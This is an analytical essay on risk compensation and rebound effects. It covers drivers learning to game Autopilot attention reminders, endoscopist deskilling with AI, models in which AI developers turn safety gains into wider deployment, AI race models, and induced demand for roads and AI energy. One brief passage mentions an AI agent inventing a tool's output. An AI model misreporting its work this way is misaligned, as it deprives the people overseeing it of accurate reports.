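In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied far more driving. They followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with Tesla's Autopilot, covering 12,161 miles with the system on. When Autopilot detected no force on the steering wheel, it showed a silent reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. By week four, drivers got 26 percent more first reminders per mile than in week one, but 64 percent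 fewer escalated alerts. In the seconds around an ordinary reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder ended.

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the system did something unpleasant. Anyone who judged the safeguard only by the number of escalated alerts would have thought attention was improving. Mueller and colleagues also see reason for hope, because drivers who can learn a system's limits so precisely could learn safer habits from a stricter system.

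*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, a longer study from the AAA Foundation, also suggests that drivers relaxed their monitoring of the automation, since system warnings became more frequent over six to eight weeks of use. However, drivers used the automation less when driving was demanding, so they had not come to trust it in all situations.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

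The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Four Polish centers introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

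In the later period, the same centers found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI and 22.4 percent of those without it. A trial run in those months would have shown a benefit from AI, even though detection with AI was no better than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomized trials may overstate the benefit in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other patients.

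The decline may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers examined patients from their waiting lists instead. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier and the patients may have differed. Rates fell most at the centers where they had initially been highest, which could be partly regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study's lead researchers called it hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

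A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after AI is removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among inexperienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after its removal. After adjustment for the mix of patients, the final rate was not significantly different from the initial one. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward, again with no significant change.

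Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have been in the habit of waiting for its markings, a habit that fades when the AI is removed. In that case, the Polish study measured reduced vigilance more than lost skill. The Norwegian count also leaves out the smallest polyps, where a decline might show first. The trial doesn't rule out a decline among experienced doctors either, because the lower end of its statistical interval corresponds to a detection rate of about 23 percent after AI, which would be a drop nearly as large as the Polish one.

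A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes the habit explanation less convincing. It analyzed 4,712 patients at a center that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, and found that detection without AI did not decline. But three years of practice may have improved the doctors' skills enough to hide some loss.

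Patients may still be better off while the AI stays on. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals that received the AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at those that did not. The comparison hospitals had no AI devices, so exposure to AI could not have depressed their results, and the Polish objection to earlier trials does not apply. The net gain of 4.9 points is smaller than the 8.1 points that Budzyń and colleagues quote from a review of 20 randomized trials, but the hospitals and patients differ too much to attribute the gap to deskilling.

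Together, the colonoscopy studies make lasting skill loss among experienced doctors seem less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. They provide little evidence about doctors who train with AI from the beginning. An editorial published with the US study raised the concern that the devices could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the devices are removed.

### Can users learn how far to trust an AI system?

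People may learn how far to trust AI, as they did with search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies that an agent's plan is harder to judge than search results, that AI capabilities are changing too fast for people to adapt, and that better reasoning can make some failures worse, such as an agent inventing a tool's output. The point about speed holds even for chatbots, because the trust a user has learned from one version may be wrong for the next. The Volvos and the Teslas also received software updates while researchers were studying their drivers.

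How well users learn when to trust a system also depends on the feedback they get. Tesla's reminders arrived within seconds, and drivers learned their timing very well. But a driver who looks at a phone for a month without crashing learns little about the risk of a crash. Someone who follows a bad search result often discovers the mistake soon, while a wrong clause in a contract may go unnoticed for years. Users therefore probably calibrate their trust best where errors are frequent and obvious, and worst where errors are rare and delayed, which is where a human check would be most useful.

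Even perfectly calibrated users may let more errors through when an AI improves. Suppose a user needs one minute to check an output and loses 30 minutes to each uncaught error. When the AI errs 5 percent of the time, a check that catches 80 percent of errors saves 1.2 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. At 2 percent, it saves about half a minute, so a sensible user stops checking. The average time the user loses to checking and errors falls from 1.3 minutes per output to 0.6, but the rate of uncaught errors doubles from 1 to 2 percent. If each uncaught error also takes 100 minutes of someone else's time, the combined loss rises from 2.3 minutes per output to 2.6, whereas continued checking would have cut it to about 1.5. Better calibration would not prevent this, because the user already judges the AI correctly and the added losses fall on other people.

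Some lost skills may not be worth keeping. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

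This argument is fair when the AI does the whole task reliably, but weaker when people need the lost skill to check the AI's work. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. In the US hospitals, the AI did not improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, a flatter type of growth that can also lead to cancer, so doctors still have to find those themselves. Trivedi and colleagues imagine that junior radiologists who learn from AI annotations might come to miss the same things as the AI, and would then fail to catch its errors.

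### What a study with users would have to measure

Error rates in the finished work combine the AI's accuracy with the reviewer's care, so they can't show on their own how carefully people are checking. The most direct way to separate the two is to plant known errors in the AI's output and count how many the reviewer catches, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends for supervising agents. The paper also suggests tracking how long people spend on a review and how often they overrule the AI. Those records are easier to collect but ambiguous, since people should overrule an AI less often as it improves. Such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure without checking carefully, much as drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel to satisfy attention monitors.

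Studies that use planted errors must be fairly large. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall from 80 to 40 percent in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch takes about 23 planted errors in each of the two periods, and more if reviewers differ widely. If errors appear at a realistic rate of 2 percent, reviewers must check about 1,150 outputs per period. Planting errors more densely would shorten the study but also give reviewers a reason to stay alert.

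To measure changes in skill, the study must test participants without the AI before they first use it, during the period of use and after it is removed. It also needs a comparison group that never uses the AI, since the Polish results suggest that people who alternate between working with and without it may do worse in both conditions. Stapel, Happee and colleagues included a baseline from before use in a study of drivers, who drove for one month without support and then for two months with it. To measure delegation, the study must let participants choose which tasks to give the AI and record how difficult and risky those tasks are.

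Studies of how users' checking changes should probably last at least four weeks. A two-week study would have been misleading for two of the three Volvo groups, and the rate of first reminders in the Teslas rose until week three and then leveled off. Studies of skill should last longer. Three months in Poland was enough to raise the question of whether skill fades but not to settle it, and a skill that people use only in emergencies could fade for much longer without anyone noticing. A major update to the AI may restart these changes, so researchers would have to repeat at least the planted-error test.

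Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* that scenarios and expert ratings can estimate an AI system's effects on users before release. They also want researchers to track users' confidence and decision quality over time, because only such data can show whether the estimates were right. A developer could collect much of this data on experienced workers in a trial of a few months. But a study of trainees would have to last as long as their training, which takes years in medicine, and the AI system would probably be out of date before the results arrived.

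## How developers respond when AI systems become safer

Developers can respond even to safety improvements that users never notice. A good test result makes it easier for a developer to justify releasing an AI system more widely, letting it do more without approval, or replacing it sooner with a more capable model. If the developer does any of these, people will use a different system from the one tested, or use the tested system differently.

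Suppose a coding agent takes 10 damaging actions per 10,000 tasks and users give it a million tasks a month, which results in 1,000 damaging actions. A new safeguard halves the rate in tests, so the developer expects 500. Because of this result, the developer stops asking users to approve the agent's actions and opens it to more customers. The approvals had been stopping a third of the damaging actions, so the rate rises from 5 to 7.5 per 10,000. At 1.5 million tasks a month, the total is 1,125, and the offset share is 1.25.

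In this example, wider release raised the number of uses (n) and more autonomy raised the rate of harm per use (r). Moving to a more capable model could change r by an unknown amount, because the developer tested a different model. It could also make each failure more serious.

The economist Philip Trammell suggests in *Notes on risk compensation* that this may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model toward answers people rate highly. The method makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This is conjecture, but Trammell also built a simple model of when such a response would be large.

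### A model with one developer

Let C measure how capable a system is or how widely the developer deploys it, and let S be the amount of safety work behind it. The system either causes a catastrophe or does not. The probability that it does not, which Trammell calls survival, is

P = exp(−C/S)

Survival is certain when C is zero. It falls as C rises, but more slowly when S is large. The developer's payoff is 0 after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is the value of going without the system relative to catastrophe. The developer therefore chooses C to maximize

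P × (C + k) = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more C increases the payoff from surviving but makes survival less likely. The derivative with respect to C is

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

which is positive as long as C + k is less than S. The best choice is therefore C = S − k when S exceeds k, and zero otherwise. Putting this choice back into the formula for survival gives

P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

If k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work makes survival less likely. If k is zero, the probability of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Safety work helps only if k is negative, which means the developer considers life without the system worse than the catastrophe. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical.

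With k fixed at 1, the developer doesn't deploy when S is 1, so survival is certain. When S is 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and survival is 0.61. When S is 4, the developer chooses C = 3 and survival is 0.47. If the developer had kept C at 1 as S rose from 2 to 4, survival would have risen to 0.78, which would have cut the risk of catastrophe from 39 to 22 percent. Instead, the risk rose to 53 percent, an offset share of about 1.8.

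This happens because safety work makes added capability less risky. Doubling S halves the proportional loss of survival from each extra unit of C. A developer with k = 0 would respond by doubling C, which leaves survival unchanged. A developer with k = 1 started with a lower C, because it had something worth keeping even without the system, and so triples C from 1 to 3.

The formula for survival is only one possibility. A reader objected that some useful applications of AI pose no threat of catastrophe, and Trammell replied with another formula, P = 1 − C²/S, in which small amounts of capability carry almost no risk. With k = 0, the developer still offsets all of the safety work, and survival stays at two thirds. It matters more whether the safety work also makes highly capable systems safer. Suppose a safeguard raises S from 2 to 4 only for systems with C up to 1. The developer then does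 best by staying at C = 1, and survival rises to the full 0.78. Trammell therefore suggests improving the systems that developers were going to release anyway.

### Why survival can fall and then recover

The developer in this model can always gain by adding capability, provided the system remains safe. In practice, beyond some point, more capability or wider deployment costs more than it brings in. Suppose that point is C = 3. The table compares the results with and without this cap, still with k = 1.

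| Safety work (S) | Best C, no cap | Survival, no cap | Best C, cap of 3 | Survival, cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.78 |

With the cap, survival follows a U-shape. Until S reaches 4, the developer responds to more safety work by raising C, and survival falls. After that, the developer has no reason to raise C further, so all additional safety work raises survival. The recovery is slow, and survival does not reach 0.95 until S is about 58. The sudden change at S = 4 is unrealistic, and Trammell expects real developers would always respond at least a little.

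Aviation seems to have followed a similar path. Early safety improvements made flying common and so increased the total number of crashes. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly. Once airlines were flying roughly as they wanted to, further improvements made each flight much safer. The essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* puts the current rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money, so there was little left to gain from more risk. Trammell gives the same explanation for why racing drivers compensate more than ordinary drivers.

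The comparison with aviation is limited because airlines and regulators learned from crashes as flying became safer. If a single AI failure could be irreversible, developers might never reach the safer side of the curve.

By its own measure, the developer is better off throughout, with an expected payoff that rises from 1 when S is 1 to 1.9 when S is 4, even though the chance of survival halves. People who place a higher value on life without the system may disagree. Suppose they get the same benefits but have a k of 3. When S is 4, deployment is worth 0.47 × 6, or about 2.8, to them, less than the 3 they would have without it. With the cap in place, deployment makes them worse off from when it begins until S reaches about 4.3.

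Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this range a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society to benefit. They propose licensing so that a regulator can block deployments riskier than society would accept. They remain confident that such measures can keep safety research beneficial overall.

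### Are developers holding back?

Developers can only relax restraint that they are already exercising. The main objection in the replies to Trammell's post is that AI companies are not holding back much for the sake of safety. If they are already developing and deploying about as fast as they can, they have little room to speed up, and safety work simply reduces risk. One test is whether companies would carry on at the same speed if all work on making AI safer stopped tomorrow. If they would, their speed does not depend on how safe they think their systems are, and compensation should be small.

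Trammell largely accepts this for the present but expects it to change. If future systems offer enormous benefits and also pose serious risks, developers will have more reason to hold back, and so more restraint to relax when safety improves. There are already some signs of restraint, such as Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A company might also train new models as fast as its computers allow while limiting who may use them or what they may do unsupervised. A safeguard would then have little effect on the pace of training but could greatly affect access and autonomy.

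The same reader pointed out that much safety research mainly reveals risk, and so helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are. Agreement matters because the developer who sees the least danger is the most likely to press ahead. Trammell counts evaluations of dangerous capabilities as research of this kind.

Revealing risk is different from reducing it. Suppose the actual S is 2, but a test convinces the developer that it is 4. With k = 1, the developer chooses C = 3, and survival is only 0.22. If a better test shows that S is 2, the developer cuts C to 1 and survival rises to 0.61, although the system itself is no safer. In both cases, the test affects risk only by changing what the developer does.

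Perceived safety can also improve faster than actual safety. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, may create a false sense of security and discourage other precautions. A false sense of security seems more likely with AI than with cars because developers can build an AI system without understanding how it works, and a technique that removes the failures they know about may leave others in place. Conversely, developers who underrate an improvement compensate less than its real effect would justify.

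Developers also take time to compensate. If outside researchers improve safety after a developer has settled on a system, that system becomes safer. In the example where S rises from 2 to 4, survival is 0.78 until the developer adjusts and 0.47 afterward. This delay makes the response harder to detect. A researcher who sees no change in developers' behavior in the month after publishing a new safety method has learned little about how the method will affect the next generation of models.

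A developer may also do less safety work of its own. Trammell calls this crowding out and does not model it, but it can reduce the benefit of outside safety work in the same way. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies that build general-purpose AI and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the AI less safe. A plausible reason is that the general-purpose company leaves safety to the specialists, who must meet the standard anyway. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together, because each then knows that the other must also work on safety.

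### What competition changes

A developer with rivals has an additional reason to use safety improvements to build more capable systems, because a rival may do so first. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. After a safety breakthrough, a company could build the same system with less risk, but competition pushes it to build a more powerful one, which can eliminate the benefit of the breakthrough.

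The model also has a "performance boundary", beyond which further performance gains are too expensive. Companies at the boundary cannot easily respond to better safety by increasing performance, so safety improvements always reduce risk, as they do beyond the cap in Trammell's model. Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good when companies care little about safety, and may be wasted on more careful companies.

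Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase total risk in practice. In the model, this happens only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and the race has a particular rule for who wins. Trammell, by contrast, expects more than full compensation whenever k is positive and developers are well short of the cap, although he thinks partial compensation is more common overall. Much of this disagreement is about whether safety methods keep working as systems become more powerful, which researchers could test.

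Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study two rival states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. In one of their examples, losing the race is much less bad than a disaster. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind has reason to wait, and above 20 percent the leader does too. Lowering the chance from 21 to 16 percent makes each deployment safer, but both states then deploy the most powerful version, so the overall risk of disaster rises. Below 17 percent, further improvements reduce the overall risk.

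More hostility between states makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety improvements more likely to help. States that are desperate to win will deploy their most powerful technology anyway, so making it safer can't make them much less cautious. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory.

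Competing developers can also build less safe systems while devoting more resources to safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide computing power between safety and performance, with more powerful systems being harder to make safe. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. If each 1 percent gain in performance makes a system 1.5 percent less safe, doubling the computing power used for both reduces the odds of avoiding disaster by about 16 percent. If the loss is only 0.5 percent, the odds improve by about 19 percent. Cheaper computing is therefore dangerous only if systems become harder to make safe quickly enough as their performance improves.

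A more recent paper, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), estimates how much of a safety gain competing developers would offset by speeding up. It models three companies racing through a period in which AI speeds up its own development, and starts from an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept their speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. If they sped up in response, as the model predicts, it would fall only to 66 percent, so they would offset about a quarter of the reduction.

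The offset is probably modest because the companies are already moving quickly. They devote half of their computing power to making models more capable, and each additional percentage point would end the period only about three days sooner. This only weakly supports the objection that racing developers have little restraint to relax, because Gan chose the model's settings to produce that speed.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, audits can lower risk by increasing safety effort, but they don't change how much each company gains from moving faster.

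In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. The experiment supports the idea that competition affects how much risk people take. But it did not test how players would respond to a safer technology, and they did not have a company or a country at stake.

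### Safety results as a condition of release

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that safeguards or good test results led companies to release AI more widely. Some developers test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards to match, so they release a system only if its safeguards are good enough. But a release shows compensation only if the company would otherwise have held the system back, and customer demand or a rival's launch could explain the same release. The best evidence would be records of release decisions in which the company stated, before testing the safeguard, what it would do with and without it.

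If a company or regulator sets a maximum acceptable risk, the policy itself allows developers to compensate for safety gains by moving faster. The AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly cap, for example 1 percent, on the existential risk that each leading company may incur. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that such a ceiling fixes the level of danger, while the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Under a rule that fixes development dates, the level of danger varies instead.

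Suppose a regulator in Trammell's model caps the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent. With S at 2, the developer may choose a C of up to 0.21. Doubling S doubles that limit to 0.42, and since the developer would like to go further in both cases, the risk stays at 10 percent. The offset share is 1, but the risk is still far below the 39 or 53 percent that the developer would choose without the cap. If the regulator had instead fixed C at 0.21, doubling S would have cut the risk to about 5 percent. Unlike a fixed limit on C, the cap depends on someone estimating the risk correctly. If the assessors believe S is 4 when it is really 2, they will approve a system with a 19 percent risk.

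## Induced demand and rebound: how cheaper work leads to more of it

People use an AI system more when its developer releases it more widely. But use can also grow without any decision by the developer, because the system makes work quicker or cheaper. In the office with the AI assistant, the staff wrote three times as many documents, although nobody told them to.

In economics, induced demand is extra use that occurs because added capacity made use quicker or easier, as when a new highway lane shortens a trip and more people make it. A rebound effect is extra use that occurs because an efficiency gain made use cheaper, as when someone buys a car that needs less fuel and drives more. In both cases each use takes less time or money, so people do things that weren't worth doing before. Neither effect requires people to feel safer, trust the system too much or lose any skill.

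### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Researchers classify rebound effects by where the extra use appears. Take a driver who switches to an electric car. Direct rebound is more use of the same service, so the driver covers more miles because each one is cheaper. Indirect rebound comes from spending the savings on something else. In MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), the management professor John Sterman describes asking students and executives what they would do with the thousands of dollars a year that an electric car can save. They often say they would buy more things and take the family to Disney World, and the emissions from that trip can exceed the reduction from the car. Economy-wide rebound comes from changes in prices, production and growth once many people switch. For example, if drivers buy less gasoline, its price may fall for everyone who still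 uses it. (Some sources, including MIT Sloan, count the effect of economic growth as indirect rebound.)

A trial that lends people electric cars for a few months could record the extra driving. Researchers would have to follow each household's whole budget to find the indirect rebound. They could not find the economy-wide rebound, because a few hundred cars do not change the price of gasoline.

The economist William Stanley Jevons made the most famous claim of backfire in 1865. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) recounts his observation that more efficient coal engines had increased total coal consumption, because they made coal more attractive and opened up new uses for it. Writers on AI often cite this "Jevons paradox" when they predict that cheaper AI will consume more energy. But growth in total consumption does not establish backfire, because coal use in an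 industrializing country would probably have grown without better engines too. Jevons's claim requires that better engines made coal use grow more than it otherwise would have.

### When extra use cancels the saving

Suppose an efficiency gain cuts both the cost of each use and the resources it consumes to a fraction g of what they were. Let e now stand for the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when its cost falls by 1 percent. If e is the same at every price, use grows by a factor of g^(−e). Total resource use then changes by a factor of

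g × g^(−e) = g^(1 − e)

The table shows what happens when cost and resources per use both fall by half, so that g is 0.5.

| Elasticity (e) | Number of uses | Total resource use | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 0.71 of the old total | 0.41 |
| 1 | twice as many | unchanged | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | 1.41 times the old total | 1.83 |

Backfire therefore requires an elasticity above 1. A partial rebound needs only some response to the lower cost, although *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* gives elastic demand, which usually means an elasticity above 1, as a condition for any direct rebound. For small efficiency gains, the share of the saving that is offset is close to the elasticity, so at an elasticity of 0.3, increased use offsets about 30 percent of the saving.

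The formula assumes that cost falls as much as resource use does. Cost often falls by less, because the resource is only part of what a user pays for. If cost falls to a fraction c, total resource use changes by a factor of g × c^(−e). *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI to check business records and other work, makes this point about the price of AI. A firm that used to check 10 percent of its transactions could afford to check all of them, but this depends on the full cost of a usable check, which includes setting up the system and having people review its findings. Suppose the AI's computing accounts for a fifth of that cost and becomes twice as efficient. Each check then costs 10 percent less. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the firm runs only about 17 percent more checks, and its computing use falls by 41 percent. It would have risen by 41 percent if the cost of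 a check had also halved.

Demand can also level off. Once the firm checks every transaction, a further fall in cost gives it little reason to check more. If the cost of a check falls by 99 percent and the firm goes from checking 10 percent of transactions to checking all of them, it runs ten times as many checks and still spends 90 percent less. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* lists other reasons why use might barely grow, such as legal limits on automation and a lack of confidence in the AI.

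The same formula applies to harm if g stands for the harm per use. If the cost of a document fell by two-thirds and the elasticity were 1, the office's output would triple. A trial that counts only errors measures neither the change in cost nor the elasticity.

### Highways that fill up again

The best-known estimate of induced demand comes from roads. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), Duranton and Turner compared the length of interstate highway lanes in each of 228 US metropolitan areas with the total distance vehicles traveled on them, using data from 1983, 1993 and 2003.

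Places with more highway have more traffic, but this doesn't by itself show that roads cause driving, because governments may build where they expect traffic to grow or where a declining city needs help. Duranton and Turner therefore looked for variation in highways that had nothing to do with modern demand for driving. They used three historical records as instruments, meaning facts that predict how much highway an area has today but should not affect driving in any other way. These were a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the railroad routes of 1898, and the routes of expeditions that explored the country between 1835 and 1850. Builders turned many old railroads into roads, and many interstates follow the explorers' paths. The explorers were looking for easy ways across the mountains and could hardly have anticipated modern commuting. But the 1947 planners favored large cities, so the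 method works only if the analysis accounts for population.

Duranton and Turner's preferred estimate is an elasticity of 1.03, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.25. A 10 percent increase in highway lanes leads to about 10 percent more driving, so each lane ends up as full as before. They also got estimates close to 1 when they compared each area with itself over time. Using the explorers' routes alone, they got 0.75, but with a margin of error that includes 1.

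Duranton and Turner traced the extra driving to current residents who drove more, to commercial traffic and to people who moved to areas with more roads. Truck traffic responded at least as strongly as other traffic, rising 10 to 20 percent when highways grew by 10 percent. Little of the new traffic had moved over from other roads, so the new highways did little to relieve those roads. A study of one new highway can't separate new traffic from diverted traffic, and Duranton and Turner warn that such studies reveal little about traffic in the city as a whole. A company that tests an AI assistant in one department has a similar problem, because it can't tell whether extra work there is new or came from another department.

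New roads may cause only a small part of the growth in traffic even when the elasticity is 1. From 1983 to 2003, the average area's interstate lanes grew by 12 percent, while driving on them slightly more than doubled. Duranton and Turner estimate that the new lanes account for about 13 percentage points of that growth. The rest came from population growth and whatever else led people to drive more.

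Chang, Indra and Maiti (2020) revisited the question in *Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?* and found that the effect varies widely around the average. Among otherwise similar cities, driving responded much more strongly to new highways in those with less traffic. This may be because some trips, such as commuting, hardly depend on congestion and make up more of the traffic in crowded cities. A detailed simulation of Greater Los Angeles in the same paper gave an elasticity of only 0.32. The table shows what these estimates imply for adding 10 percent more highway. If driving did not change, traffic per lane would fall by 9.1 percent.

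| Estimate | Elasticity | Traffic per lane | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (simulated) | 0.32 | 6.3 percent less | 0.31 |
| Cities with high traffic (90th percentile) | 0.80 | 1.9 percent less | 0.79 |
| Median | 0.92 | 0.8 percent less | 0.92 |
| Duranton and Turner's estimate | 1.03 | 0.3 percent more | 1.03 |
| Cities with low traffic (10th percentile) | 1.45 | 4.4 percent more | 1.48 |

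These results make it plausible that new highways relieve the worst congestion even if they leave average congestion unchanged. The Los Angeles figure is probably too low for the long run, because the simulation accounts for changes in how much people buy, where they shop and whether they travel by car, but not for new residents attracted by the roads, which Duranton and Turner identified as one source of additional driving.

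Even where added traffic fully offsets the new road capacity, the people in the new lanes are making trips they want to make. Self-driving cars could fill roads in the same way, by making an hour in traffic less of a burden.

### How much of an energy saving people take back

Measured energy rebounds are usually smaller than the response to new highways, and Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, cite a long-run rebound of about 32 percent for road transport. They expect a smaller rebound in commercial buildings, because people don't heat a room past the point of comfort or work longer hours just because heating is cheaper, and a larger one in manufacturing, where lower costs can increase production.

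A likely reason for the difference from highways is that a congested road is free to enter, so the main deterrent to an extra trip is the time it takes, which a new lane reduces. Fuel is only part of the cost of driving, and a car that uses half as much still takes just as long to reach its destination.

He and colleagues use these rebounds to predict what AI will do to energy use in US buildings, factories and freight. In their model, the net change in energy use is

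αE × [(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + E_new

Here E is the energy that AI could affect, α is the share of it where people have adopted AI, η is the efficiency gain, and ε is the growth in activity that follows. E_new is the energy used by services that did not exist before AI. Without such services, total energy use rises when ε exceeds η/(1 − η), so a 20 percent efficiency gain raises energy use only if activity grows by more than 25 percent. The separate term for new services is useful because an elasticity can only multiply existing use, which is zero for a new service.

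At full adoption, the model predicts that commercial buildings will use less energy while industry and transport use more. The total increase is about 630 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the 176 used by all US data centers in 2023. But that total depends heavily on how much activity is assumed to grow. At the midpoint of the assumed ranges, transport uses about 20 percent less energy per unit of activity, a saving that 25 percent more activity would cancel, and its activity grows by about 70 percent. If a rebound of 32 percent means that people take back 32 percent of the saving, activity would grow by only about 8 percent. When He and colleagues converted the rebound estimates more conservatively, the predicted increase roughly halved. They also note that no one has yet estimated rebounds from AI in these sectors, so their rebound estimates all come from other technologies.

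### Energy per AI task and total energy use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and major providers reported three times as many active users.

These figures could reflect backfire, but they also fit a case in which better models caused most of the growth in use. If electricity per task fell to a tenth and total electricity use rose by half, people ran 15 times as many tasks. If cost per task fell as fast as electricity per task and caused all of that growth, the elasticity is about 1.2, which implies backfire. But AI models also became much more capable, and people would have used them more even at the old price. If better models alone would have raised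 use tenfold, the lower cost added only another 50 percent, and the elasticity is about 0.18. In that case, efficiency reduced electricity use by 85 percent from what it would otherwise have been.

The kind of task has also changed. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning through a problem or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Part of the increase comes from these more energy-intensive tasks, so fifteenfold is too high an estimate of growth in the number of tasks. To measure the rebound properly, researchers would need a price change unrelated to quality. A provider could create one by offering randomly chosen customers a discount on an unchanged model.

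Companies' emissions totals have the same ambiguity. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite efficiency improvements. This does not show that the improvements caused the increase.

Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), which looks for the most efficient model for each kind of task, explicitly does not claim that savings per task lower total energy use. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) adds that cheaper output can lead to longer answers as well as more queries. It also finds that measurements on small or poorly optimized systems overestimate the energy per query by 4 to 20 times. A pre-deployment test on such a system could therefore overstate the energy per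 query while missing most of the growth in use.

MIT Sloan used the climate simulator En-ROADS to estimate that AI will directly contribute about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. Without new climate policy, a fourfold drop in the energy AI needs would make a negligible difference, which MIT Sloan attributes to direct rebound, meaning that people use AI more as it becomes more efficient. AI's small contribution must also be part of the reason, because even if nobody used AI more, a fourfold drop could prevent at most three quarters of that 0.1°C.

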